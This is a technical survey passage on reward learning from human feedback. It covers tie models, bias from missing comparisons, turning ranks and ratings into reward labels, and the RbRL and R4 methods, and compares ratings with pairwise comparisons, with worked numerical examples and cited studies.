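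Policies trained with the tie models also recognised ties better. In one setting, a policy trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of new clear pairs but 33% of new ties. Training on both clear pairs and ties with the Rao-Kupper loss changed these figures to 75% and 72%. However, the Bradley-Terry runs treated the slightly better translation in each tied pair as an outright winner, so the experiment does not show whether tie models work better than counting a tie as half a win for each translation.

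*Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the Rao-Kupper model to train a reward model for generated video. It explains that training with the ordinary loss often gives tied videos very different scores, while the tie-aware loss keeps their scores nearly equal. It fixes the Rao-Kupper parameter at $\theta = 5$, which implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. A poor choice of $\theta$ could distort the score differences, so estimating it from raters' actual ties is safer.

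Human votes confirm that the treatment of ties can change a result. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided than Bradley-Terry scores predict. To match the votes, they had to multiply the score gap by 1.37 when they dropped ties, by 1.21 when they used Davidson's model, and by 1.19 when they counted ties as half-wins. Their corrected model, which included ties, barely changed the order of models on the leaderboard. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also ranks models with both half-wins and Davidson's model.

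All of these methods treat a tie as evidence about quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a weak preference may instead mean that the difference was hard to notice. Two long proofs may look equally good to a rater who misses an error in one. A tie model would then pull their scores together, and more such ties would reinforce the mistake. Xing shows that it is generally impossible to distinguish a small difference in value from a lack of attention using comparisons alone.

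### When missing comparisons depend on the ranks

Leaving pairs out is harmless under some conditions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that Bradley-Terry training weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the recorded preferences fit the model exactly, these weights do not change the preferences learned for the compared pairs. Otherwise, the learned preferences are a compromise that favours the most frequent pairs.

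This result takes the recorded preferences as given. If a comparison's outcome affects whether it is recorded, the records are biased, even when the raters follow the model perfectly. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* studies this problem by assuming that each rater forms a full ranking and that some process then hides part of it.

In its example, A, B and C have strengths of 14, 5 and 1, and the data contain only each rater's top two. A programmer then treats these two as if the rater had compared nothing else:

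| Pair | True chance that the first wins | Share of recorded wins | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| A and C | 93% | 76% | 15% |
| B and C | 83% | 56% | 3% |

C appears in the data only when it has done unusually well, so its many last places are missing from it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to unlimited records of this kind gives strengths of about 3.2, 1.3 and 1 instead of 14, 5 and 1, which makes C look almost as good as B.

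Naming the top two of three targets in order determines the whole ranking, so including the last target in the likelihood is enough to remove the bias. For longer lists, the likelihood also needs to include every target the rater saw but did not name. If a rater names A and then B, the probability with our usual four scores is 0.731 if the rater saw only those two, but $0.644 \times 0.665 = 0.428$ if the rater chose them from all four. *Modelling rankings in R* warns that many packages support only one of these cases, so using the wrong package can introduce the bias without any error message.

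In the example, the strengths are distorted, but the order A, B, C is preserved. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* proves that if full rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the process hides positions without regard to which targets occupy them, the better of two targets still wins most of their recorded comparisons. However, a reward model needs accurate gaps between the targets' scores as well as the correct order.

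When rankings don't follow the Plackett-Luce model, even the inferred order can reverse. Suppose 80% of raters rank A, B, C, 10% rank B, C, A, and 10% rank C, B, A. If the data record only each rater's comparison between second and third place, A appears only when it comes last. It therefore loses every comparison it appears in, even though 80% of raters rank it first.

A process that depends on the targets themselves can do similar damage under any model, for example if raters report a particular robot's attempts only when they go badly. Collecting more of this data cannot reveal the problem, because the data contains no record of the missing comparisons. The safest approach is to choose the pairs at random before anyone judges them and to record every pair shown, including those the rater skipped. On 5,000 people's sushi rankings, keeping one random pair per person recovered the overall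 order better than keeping the same number of pairs but always from the same two positions.

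## How can a rank or a rating become a single number?

In reward learning, a "score" can be either a label that someone gives a trajectory before training, which the reward model learns to predict, or the model's own output, learned from comparisons. Rankings need to be translated into scores before training only if the model trains on labels, although Metz and colleagues write that a reward model cannot learn from rankings without this step. The Bradley-Terry loss requires no such labels, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and neither does the Plackett-Luce loss, because both need only the order.

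Labels are still convenient because they let a model train on one target at a time with ordinary regression, and they let a single dataset mix rankings with ratings.

### Numbering the ranks

Suppose a rater again ranks the household robot's four trajectories A, B, C and D. There are several standard ways to turn the ranks into labels:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
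| Borda count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal scores | 1.03 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1.03 |

A target's Borda count is the number of other targets it beats. For one complete ranking, this gives another evenly spaced scale, but it also works for several rankings or an incomplete one. If one rater ranks four targets A, B, C, D and a second ranks them B, A, C, D, the average counts for A, B, C and D are 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0. Borda labelling uses the count as the score, while Bradley-Terry training on all pairs uses the same counts as evidence about the scores.

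Normal scores assume that quality follows a bell curve. For a ranking of four, they are the average values of the highest, second-highest, third-highest and lowest of four random draws from a standard normal distribution. The gaps between scores are wider at the ends, where a bell curve has fewer values. With nine targets, the gap between first and second place is 0.55, twice the gap between fourth and fifth.

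The rater did not supply the equal spacing between Borda labels. If A, B and C are all nearly perfect and D breaks every plate, the ranking is still A, B, C, D, and the labels are still 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the true values are 3, 2.9, 2.8 and −5, and the robot can choose between a risky method that produces A or D with equal probability and a safe one that always produces C. The risky method is worth −1 on average and the safe one 2.8. Under the Borda labels, the risky method averages 1.5 and the safe one 1, so a policy trained on them would choose the risky method and break the plates half of the time.

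### First place in a poor batch

Labels based on ranks also don't reflect how good the batch was. Suppose the rater ranks another four trajectories, E, F, G and H, all of them worse than D. E gets the same Borda label as A. Of the 16 comparisons between the two batches, the labels order six correctly, reverse six and tie four. Pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses avoid this error because they don't fix the difference in level between the batches. The reward model then has to infer that difference from features the trajectories share.

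The same dependence arises when wins are used directly as rewards. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated images, notes that comparing all $G$ outputs in a group with each other takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight. Comparing each output with only a few others reduces that number, but makes its reward depend on which others it is compared with. The proposed model therefore learns partly from pairs but scores each output separately during policy training.

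Another solution is to use anchors, which are targets that appear in more than one batch. If the rater sees D again alongside E, F, G and H and ranks it first, then A, B and C, which ranked above D, must also be better than the whole second batch. This gives the order but not the size of the difference, because D never loses to anything in the second batch. An anchor of middling quality, which wins some comparisons in each batch and loses others, gives a better estimate. To produce labels, two anchors can be given fixed values, such as 0 for a known failure and 10 for a known success. The labels then share a zero and a unit, though the spacing between the anchors is still an assumption. Anchors take up places in every batch, and they work only if the rater judges them the same way each time.

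Direct comparisons between batches also link them. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compared answers to different prompts instead of two answers to the same prompt, using an existing reward model as the rater. To test each new reward model, the paper used it to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt, then scored that answer with the existing model. With 40,000 comparisons, pairs from different prompts gave better results than pairs from the same prompt. The benefit was greatest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, so that comparing them gave the new model little information.

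These results may not apply to people. A reward model can score both a poem and a piece of tax advice, but a person may have no sensible way to say which is the better answer. If the existing reward model learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the differences between its scores for different prompts are also partly arbitrary.

### Labelling winners 1 and losers 0

Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler way to learn from comparisons. They label every winner 1 and every loser 0, ignore which answers were paired, and train an ordinary classifier to predict a single answer's label. They use the classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the reward.

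In the ranking of A to D, A gets the label 1 in all three of its comparisons, B in two, C in one and D in none. The classifier therefore learns each target's share of wins, which is its Borda count divided by three. Suppose instead that many raters compare randomly chosen pairs of these trajectories, following the Bradley-Terry model with true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The classifier would learn:

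| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score, shifted to average zero | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Chance of label 1 | 0.855 | 0.627 | 0.373 | 0.145 |
| Log-odds | 1.77 | 0.52 | −0.52 | −1.77 |

The order is right, but the gaps are not equal. Sun and colleagues argue that the order is what matters. They call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if, for any two targets with different true rewards,

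$$(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)(r_i - r_j) > 0.$$

$\hat r$ is therefore a strictly increasing function of the true reward. A classifier that labels both members of a pair correctly also orders them correctly, so the chance of a wrong order is at most the sum of the chances of mislabelling each one.

Order consistency is enough for choosing the best of several finished answers, which is how Sun and colleagues tested their models, but not for a policy that must weigh uncertain outcomes. The Borda labels in the broken-plates example were order-consistent but still favoured the wrong method. The classifier also needs each answer to be compared with a fair selection of others. If weak answers were compared only with weaker ones, they would all be labelled 1, just as E gets the same label as A.

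In more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets, the classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The reward models in these training runs were small networks or decision trees that took a fixed numerical summary of each answer as input, so the result may differ when training changes the whole language model. The InstructGPT raters disagreed about 27% of the time. If they made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong about 16% of the time, which falls in the range that favours classification.

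### Regression and learned thresholds

The simplest way to learn from ratings is to minimise the squared error $(r - y)^2$ between the model's score $r$ and the rating $y$. This treats every step on the rating scale as equally large. With enough data, the model predicts the average rating for each trajectory, so a trajectory rated 1 and 5 stars gets the same score as one rated 3 stars twice.

*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which regression worked better than comparisons. The developers fine-tuned the same kind of vision-language model once on human scores for single images and once on pairs of images, then used each resulting reward model to train an image generator. The reward model trained on scores led to better-looking images with fewer visual errors. The developers attribute this to the absolute scores, which show how good an image is and not only which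 of two is better. Their comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

Ordinal regression avoids the assumption of equal steps. *Beyond Binary Preferences* sets out the standard version, in which the model learns thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \dots$ that divide the range of scores into one interval per rating. The probability of a rating no higher than $k$ is

$$P(y \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r),$$

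and the probability of exactly $k$ is the difference between this value for $k$ and for $k-1$. Suppose the thresholds for a five-star scale are −3, −1, 0.5 and 2, and trajectory B has a score of 1. The predictions are:

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.101 | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.269 |

If the rater gives four stars, the loss is $-\log 0.354 \approx 1.04$. An alternative, the all-threshold loss, treats the rating as a series of yes-or-no answers. Four stars means the score should lie above the first three thresholds and below the fourth, and the loss adds a logistic penalty for each threshold. The loss grows with the number of thresholds on the wrong side of the score, so it is larger when a five-star trajectory gets a score in the one-star range than when it gets one in the four-star range.

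Adding the same constant to all the scores and thresholds doesn't change the model's predictions, so the zero point is still arbitrary. But a score's position relative to the thresholds is meaningful. In this example, a score of 3 means that five stars is the most likely rating under the model. Training also has to keep the thresholds from growing too large. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves, for graded comparisons, that if the model places every example in the right interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always reduces the loss. It adds a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this, and the same argument applies to ratings.

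Its experiments also use graded comparisons, where the thresholds apply to the difference between two scores instead of a single score. Learning the thresholds together with the reward model predicted the exact grade for 30% of new pairs, compared with at most 16% when thresholds were fitted afterwards to reward models trained in other ways. This suggests that the thresholds help shape the scores as well as convert them into grades.

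### Rating classes for robot behaviour

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose another model of ratings, here called RbRL. A person watches one short clip at a time and assigns it to a class such as "bad", "ok" or "good". The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and their sum, with later rewards counting slightly less, is the clip's return. RbRL rescales the returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, then divides this range into one interval per class. If class $i$ runs from $b_i$ to $b_{i+1}$, a clip with rescaled return $x$ falls in that class with probability

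$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-k(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(x-b_j)(x-b_{j+1})}}.$$

The product $(x-b_i)(x-b_{i+1})$ is negative only when $x$ lies between $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, so the class whose interval contains $x$ gets the highest probability. The constant $k$ represents how consistent the rater is. Training minimises the negative log probability of the class the rater chose.

RbRL sets the boundaries between classes by counting how many clips the rater put in each one. Suppose the rater calls A and B good, C ok and D bad. Their returns of 2, 1, 0 and −1 rescale to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The rater used "bad" once, so the first boundary goes midway between the two lowest returns, at 0.17. The next one goes between C and B, at 0.5. With $k = 30$, the model gives B a 98.5% chance of being rated good. This method adapts to strict and lenient raters because each interval always contains as many clips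 as the rater put in that class.

One weakness is that training pulls all "ok" clips towards the same return, even if some are clearly better than others. White and colleagues describe the probability of a class as highest at the centre of its interval, which is roughly true for middle classes such as "ok". For the top and bottom classes, the formula gives the highest probability at the ends of the scale.

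White and colleagues first tested RbRL with simulated raters against a method that learns from comparisons, giving each the same number of questions. Adding rating classes helped a walking robot, for which ratings did better than comparisons with five or six classes. It hurt a four-legged robot, for which ratings did better with two or three. White and colleagues suggest that the simulated rater's evenly spaced boundaries between classes caused this difference. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that moving such boundaries changed how well a simulated cheetah learned to run.

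In a study by White and colleagues, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs. Participants gave more ratings than comparisons in the same time. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons for the cheetah, and better for a swimming robot. Ratings look better still when only the three best participants in each task are included, but this is weak evidence because those participants were chosen by their results. With six or seven people per task, the study supports little more than the claim that ratings can work about as well as comparisons.

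### R4: comparing ranks with ratings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replace the class boundaries with ranks. Their method is called Ranked Return Regression for RL, or R4. Given ratings from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best), it repeats the following steps:

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each rating class.
2. Add up the predicted rewards of each trajectory to get its return.
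3. Rank the returns from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the squared differences between the ranks and the ratings.

If $\hat R(\tau_i)$ is the rank of trajectory $\tau_i$ and $c(\tau_i)$ its rating, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

In an example from Kharyal and colleagues, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model's returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The model swaps the first and third, so the loss is $\frac{1}{3}(1 + 0 + 1) \approx 0.67$. The correct order would give a loss of zero.

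Ordinary ranks are hard to train on because a small change in a return usually leaves its rank unchanged, so the slope of the loss is usually zero. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as two returns approach each other. A setting controls the tradeoff between smoothness and accuracy. R4 also combines 64 draws to make each update more reliable.

R4 uses evenly spaced numbers for the ratings, but it doesn't impose that spacing on the rewards, because it compares the ratings with the ranks of the returns, not the returns themselves. It also avoids the problem of the poor batch, because a trajectory rated "bad" keeps the number 0 whichever trajectories the algorithm draws with it. R4 still discards some of the information in an absolute rating. Any increasing transformation of the returns leaves the ranks and the loss unchanged, so R4 learns which trajectories are better but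 not how good a "good" trajectory is.

### What R4 guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises the R4 loss if and only if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The solution set therefore contains the rater's true reward function and no function that contradicts the ratings. RbRL has no such guarantee, because the true returns within a class may not lie at the values that minimise its loss.

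The proof assumes that the ratings contain no errors, so that each class covers a separate range of true returns. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the soft ranks equal the exact ranks. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by allowing an error below $(\sqrt{2n}-2)/(n-2)$, or 0.41 for four classes. This matters because exact ranks have no slope, so a model could not learn from them by gradient descent.

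The guarantee is also limited, because many reward functions order the classes correctly but differ in how they order trajectories within a class and in the size of the gaps. Bradley-Terry training on pairs from different classes would give a similar guarantee, because its loss can approach zero only if every pair is in the right order. Kharyal and colleagues did not test this simpler use of ratings, so their experiments don't show whether soft ranks are better than pairs.

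For ratings with errors, they show that the best soft rank for a trajectory is its average rating. So R4 should still find the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average, although this analysis ignores how errors affect which trajectories the algorithm draws. In a simulated balancing task where they moved some ratings up or down by one class, R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as RbRL did with 10% changed.

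### How R4 performed in simulation

In the first set of experiments, both methods learned from the same fixed collection of simulated ratings. R4 had the higher average final return in all three tasks: −20 against −39 for a robot arm reaching for a target, 9,212 against 8,486 for a double pendulum, and 3,638 against 1,746 for a running cheetah. With only five runs per method, the evidence is moderate. The difference in final return was statistically significant only for the arm ($p = 0.040$), though R4 also learned significantly faster in the other two tasks.

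The second set collected feedback while the agent was learning and added PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from comparisons. The table gives the average return at the end of training.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
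| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 came first in five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. Kharyal and colleagues report that its returns were significantly higher than every other method's in four of them. But some of their p-values look too small for five runs. For the walking task, R4 and QPA had standard deviations of 173 and 199. A test on five runs each with those figures gives $p \approx 0.4$, not the reported 0.005. Their test may have treated episodes from the same run as independent.

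The simulated ratings were also unusually detailed. In the walking task, the simulated rater used 16 classes at first and ten later, and it never made a mistake. A rating with 16 equally likely classes carries four bits, while a comparison carries at most one. Each method was allowed the same number of answers, so R4 could receive far more information than the methods based on comparisons, although those methods showed twice as many clips. This doesn't explain R4's large lead over RbRL, since both used ratings. RbRL is sensitive to the number of classes, while R4 did equally well with every number tested in the reaching task.

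### R4 with eight people

Eight people then rated clips of the robot arm, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They could choose how many classes to use and add new ones if a clip fell outside their scale. They used four to 12 classes and found the work easy. Kharyal and colleagues took 100 ratings per person and task, trained five reward models on them with each method, and trained an agent on each reward model. R4 again did better than RbRL. Its average return was −28 for the arm, compared with −45 for RbRL, and 1,410 for the hopper, compared with 724. The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, yet R4 did almost as well with their ratings as with simulated ones.

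This is encouraging, because people's ratings are messier than any of the simulated errors. But most participants worked in computer science. Nobody gave comparisons, so the study shows only that R4 makes better use of ratings than RbRL does. Letting people choose many classes also favoured the method that is less sensitive to the number of classes. Some participants put a single clip in a class, which could cause trouble for R4. Every draw includes one trajectory from each class, so that clip appears in every draw, and a mistake in its rating would affect every update.

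### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Language-model researchers can compare regression with Bradley-Terry more directly, because some datasets contain both kinds of feedback on the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made the first such comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters scored two answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, with no option for a tie, and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

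The two kinds of feedback agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Subtracting one rating from the other would have missed these preferences, and Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that reward models trained on comparisons made this way performed worse.

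The reward models were trained from a 70-billion-parameter language model and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss in the table multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to the strength of the preference.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
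| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons perform practically equally, since the sampling error on each figure is about half a point. Combining the two gave a small gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. Because the same people rated the answers just before comparing them, the comparisons may be more careful or more similar to the ratings than if collected alone.

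The models differed more in their scores than in their accuracy. The regression model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4 and kept the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer could discard every answer that scored below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and were useful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the same data with 40 smaller language models. Regression did better than Bradley-Terry training for 37 of them, with an average accuracy of 76% against 63%. They conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the starting model, and report that Bradley-Terry training was less stable and overfitted more.

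Much of this gap probably comes from the training procedure. The Bradley-Terry models were trained for one pass through the data without using preference strength, while the regression models were trained for two passes. The regression models also predicted five ratings, which the researchers combined using weights chosen for accuracy on held-out comparisons. For an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ahrabian and colleagues report 83.2% with regression and 68.7% with Bradley-Terry. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained the same model on graded comparisons from the same source and reached 84.3% with learned thresholds. Its plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on the benchmark, or about 15%. Comparisons can match ratings on a small model too, if training works well and uses the strength of each preference.

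Later projects have tended to use comparisons or combine the two formats. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor dataset, trains its standard reward models with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each quality level and uses labels such as "good" or "bad" to tie those levels to absolute quality. It reports improvements of 2.9% to 7.4% on four benchmarks.

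Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on comparisons and ratings together. The network has one output for comparisons and a set of outputs for ratings, and its loss is the sum of a Bradley-Terry loss and a squared error. The two datasets need not contain the same answers. Training on both is meant to make it harder for a policy to exploit mistakes in the reward model, especially on prompts unlike those in the training data.

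They tested this by using each reward model to choose the best of up to 405 answers and to train policies. A larger reward model then judged the results. Stronger optimisation eventually made the answers worse by this standard with several existing methods, but the answers kept improving with joint training. The comparison output did about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings, so the ratings seem to help mainly by improving the features that both outputs share. Training two separate models and averaging their scores was less reliable, because the weaker rating model made the combination worse than comparisons alone when choosing among many answers. The judge had itself learned from preferences, so these tests don't show whether people would see the same improvement.

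## When can a batch be split into independent absolute judgements?

Regression on ratings treats every rating as a separate observation. However, raters usually judge targets in batches, and ratings from one sitting may be related for reasons other than the quality of the targets. In RLHF-Blender, Metz and colleagues split a batch into single absolute judgements if the feedback contains no ordering. For a group of ratings, they justify the split by assuming conditional independence, meaning that, given the true scores, the error in one rating does not help predict the error in another.

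### The assumption behind the split

Suppose a rater gives the ratings $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to trajectories with true scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Splitting the batch replaces the probability of all the ratings together with a product:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid r_i).$$

If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread, maximising this product means minimising the sum of squared differences between ratings and scores. How the ratings are batched then doesn't affect training, because the sum is the same however its terms are grouped.

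The equation allows the ratings in a batch to be similar. If the household robot clears the table well four times, the true scores predict four high ratings. The equation fails if the rater is strict and takes a star off each rating, because the errors are then correlated.

The split also fails if a rating depends on the other trajectories in the batch. Conditional independence alone would give a product of terms $P(y_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_n)$, and a mediocre trajectory could then get a higher rating because it followed a terrible one. Splitting needs the stronger assumption that each rating depends only on its own target.

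### Batches of demonstrations

Metz and colleagues give a batch of demonstrations as their example of feedback without an ordering. The demonstrations come without values, so the learner must assign them. RLHF-Blender suggests assigning each one the highest possible reward. In their later framework, Metz and colleagues use a value of 1, or less if the demonstration has a confidence score.

Giving every demonstration the maximum score of 1 erases the differences between excellent and decent ones. It also lets a reward model fit a batch of demonstrations perfectly by outputting 1 for every behaviour. To prevent this, training needs either lower scores for other behaviour or a comparison, such as LEOPARD's rule that good demonstrations rank above the agent's own trajectories.

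Another option is to treat each demonstration $\tau_i$ as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown:

$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{\tau} e^{\beta r(\tau)}}.$$

A constant reward no longer fits perfectly, because it makes every trajectory equally likely. But the product is valid only if the person chose each demonstration independently, with better ones more likely. Someone who shows five different methods for variety violates this. So does someone who always starts on the left side of the table, and the product then counts one habit as five pieces of evidence that the left side should come first.

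Ratings require weaker assumptions about how the batch was chosen. The learner takes the targets as given, so a system could show raters only the robot's failures without biasing the ratings, as long as the raters judge each failure on its own. This no longer holds when people choose what to rate. Metz and colleagues point out that such targets do not follow the system's known sampling distribution, and that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down often signals a very positive or very negative reaction. If an answer deserves four stars but only people who would give it five respond, its average rating will be five, even if they respond independently.

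### Five ratings worth 1.67

Suppose one rater scores five of the robot's attempts, and we want to know how good they were on average. Let $v$ be the variance of the error in one rating and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors in any two. If half of the variance comes from the rater's strictness and half from separate slips, $\rho = 0.5$. The number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise average is

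$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.67.$$

Even unlimited ratings from this person would be worth only two independent ones, because more ratings average out the slips but not the strictness.

The same correlation makes differences within the batch more reliable:

| Quantity | Error variance if independent | Error variance if $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
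| Average of five ratings | $0.2v$ | $0.6v$ |
| Difference between two ratings | $2v$ | $v$ |

Splitting therefore gives the wrong weight to both. Write $e_i = y_i - r_i$ for the error in each rating and $\bar e$ for the average error. With $v = 1$, the loss after splitting and the loss that accounts for the correlation are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split}} = \sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 + 5\,\bar e^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = 2\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 + \tfrac{5}{3}\,\bar e^2.$$

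The split loss gives the overall level of the batch three times the weight it deserves, and the differences within the batch only half.

If the rater's error is a constant offset, differences within the batch are exactly right. Suppose trajectories A, B, C and D deserve 5, 4, 3 and 2 stars. A strict rater sees A and B and takes off one star, while a lenient rater sees C and D and adds one:

| | A | B | C | D |
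|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved stars | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater | strict | strict | lenient | lenient |
| Rating | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

After splitting, regression gives A the same score as C, and B the same score as D. A learner given the rater's identity with each rating can still rely on A being one star better than B, and C one star better than D. Splitting discards these differences unless the record keeps the rater or batch with each rating. Even then, these four ratings can't show how A compares with C.

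The effect of differences in rater strictness depends on who rates what. If trajectories are assigned to raters at random, these differences favour no trajectory on average, and they average out with enough raters. Splitting the batch then adds noise but no systematic error. If a single rater judges everything, a constant offset only moves the zero point, which is often harmless. The problem is serious when strictness correlates with some feature of the targets. For example, if experts rate all the difficult tasks and are stricter than other raters, the reward model will learn to score answers to difficult tasks lower.

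### Strict and lenient raters

Machine translation researchers can measure how strict annotators are unusually directly, because organisers have asked many people to score the same outputs. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, examined scores from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation. For each of six language pairs, 8 to 17 annotators scored the same 100 or so translated segments in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

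The annotators used the scale very differently. One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52, while most others gave some scores below 25. Another put nearly all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had tick marks. In an extreme case, an annotator used only the five values from 83 to 87. Since they all scored the same segments, these differences come from the annotators. A constant offset describes the lenient annotator reasonably well but not the one who clustered scores at the tick marks.

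Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how such differences affect a result. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three translators judged every output, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the nearly 140,000 ratings. They called a ranking of systems stable if every significant difference between systems in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

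Giving all the translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations ungrouped. With this grouping, a rater's general strictness affects every system equally. A weaker arrangement, which also balances strictness, gave each rater the same number of outputs from every system, but from different documents. This helped a lot, but usually less than keeping each document with one rater, so raters seem to differ in how they judge particular texts as well as in overall strictness. These results concern expert raters and the ranking of whole systems, so they do not show how much a reward model would gain from the same design.

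### The influence of earlier targets

A rater's strictness can stay the same for a whole batch or change from one target to the next. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with circles, whose true order by size is known. Online workers saw the circles one at a time and rated each one's size relative to the whole set on a ten-point scale. They could not change earlier answers.

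In one experiment, two groups of 25 workers finished by rating the same five large circles. The group that had first seen five small circles rated the large ones 8.99 on average. The other group, which had first seen the same large circles in a different order, rated them 6.78 on average the second time.

Part of this gap is expected, because the workers had to judge each circle against its set. Perfect answers would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. Many real scales also use relative terms such as "above average", so a rating can depend partly on the rest of the batch, which is a reason to be careful about splitting. A clearer sign of bias is that the second group's average for the same five circles fell from 7.94 on the first showing to 6.78 on the second, although each circle's place in the set had not changed.

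Wang and Pananjady explain such shifts with a simple model. If the $t$-th target ranks $k$-th from the bottom among those seen so far, its expected score is

$$\frac{k}{t+1}.$$

The first target always gets 1/2, since the rater has nothing to compare it with. Suppose five circles appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 5 is the largest. The last circle is larger than the first but gets a lower score, 2/6, because it ranks second from the bottom. Wang and Pananjady prove that this scoring rule minimises the expected squared error for a rater who starts with no knowledge of the set, so even a careful rater could score a larger circle below a smaller one.

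Fifty workers rated this sequence and were then asked whether the first or last circle was larger. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 had given ratings that disagreed with the true order. If a rater's offset changes during the batch, subtracting one rating from another doesn't cancel it, so differences between ratings are most reliable for targets the rater saw close together.

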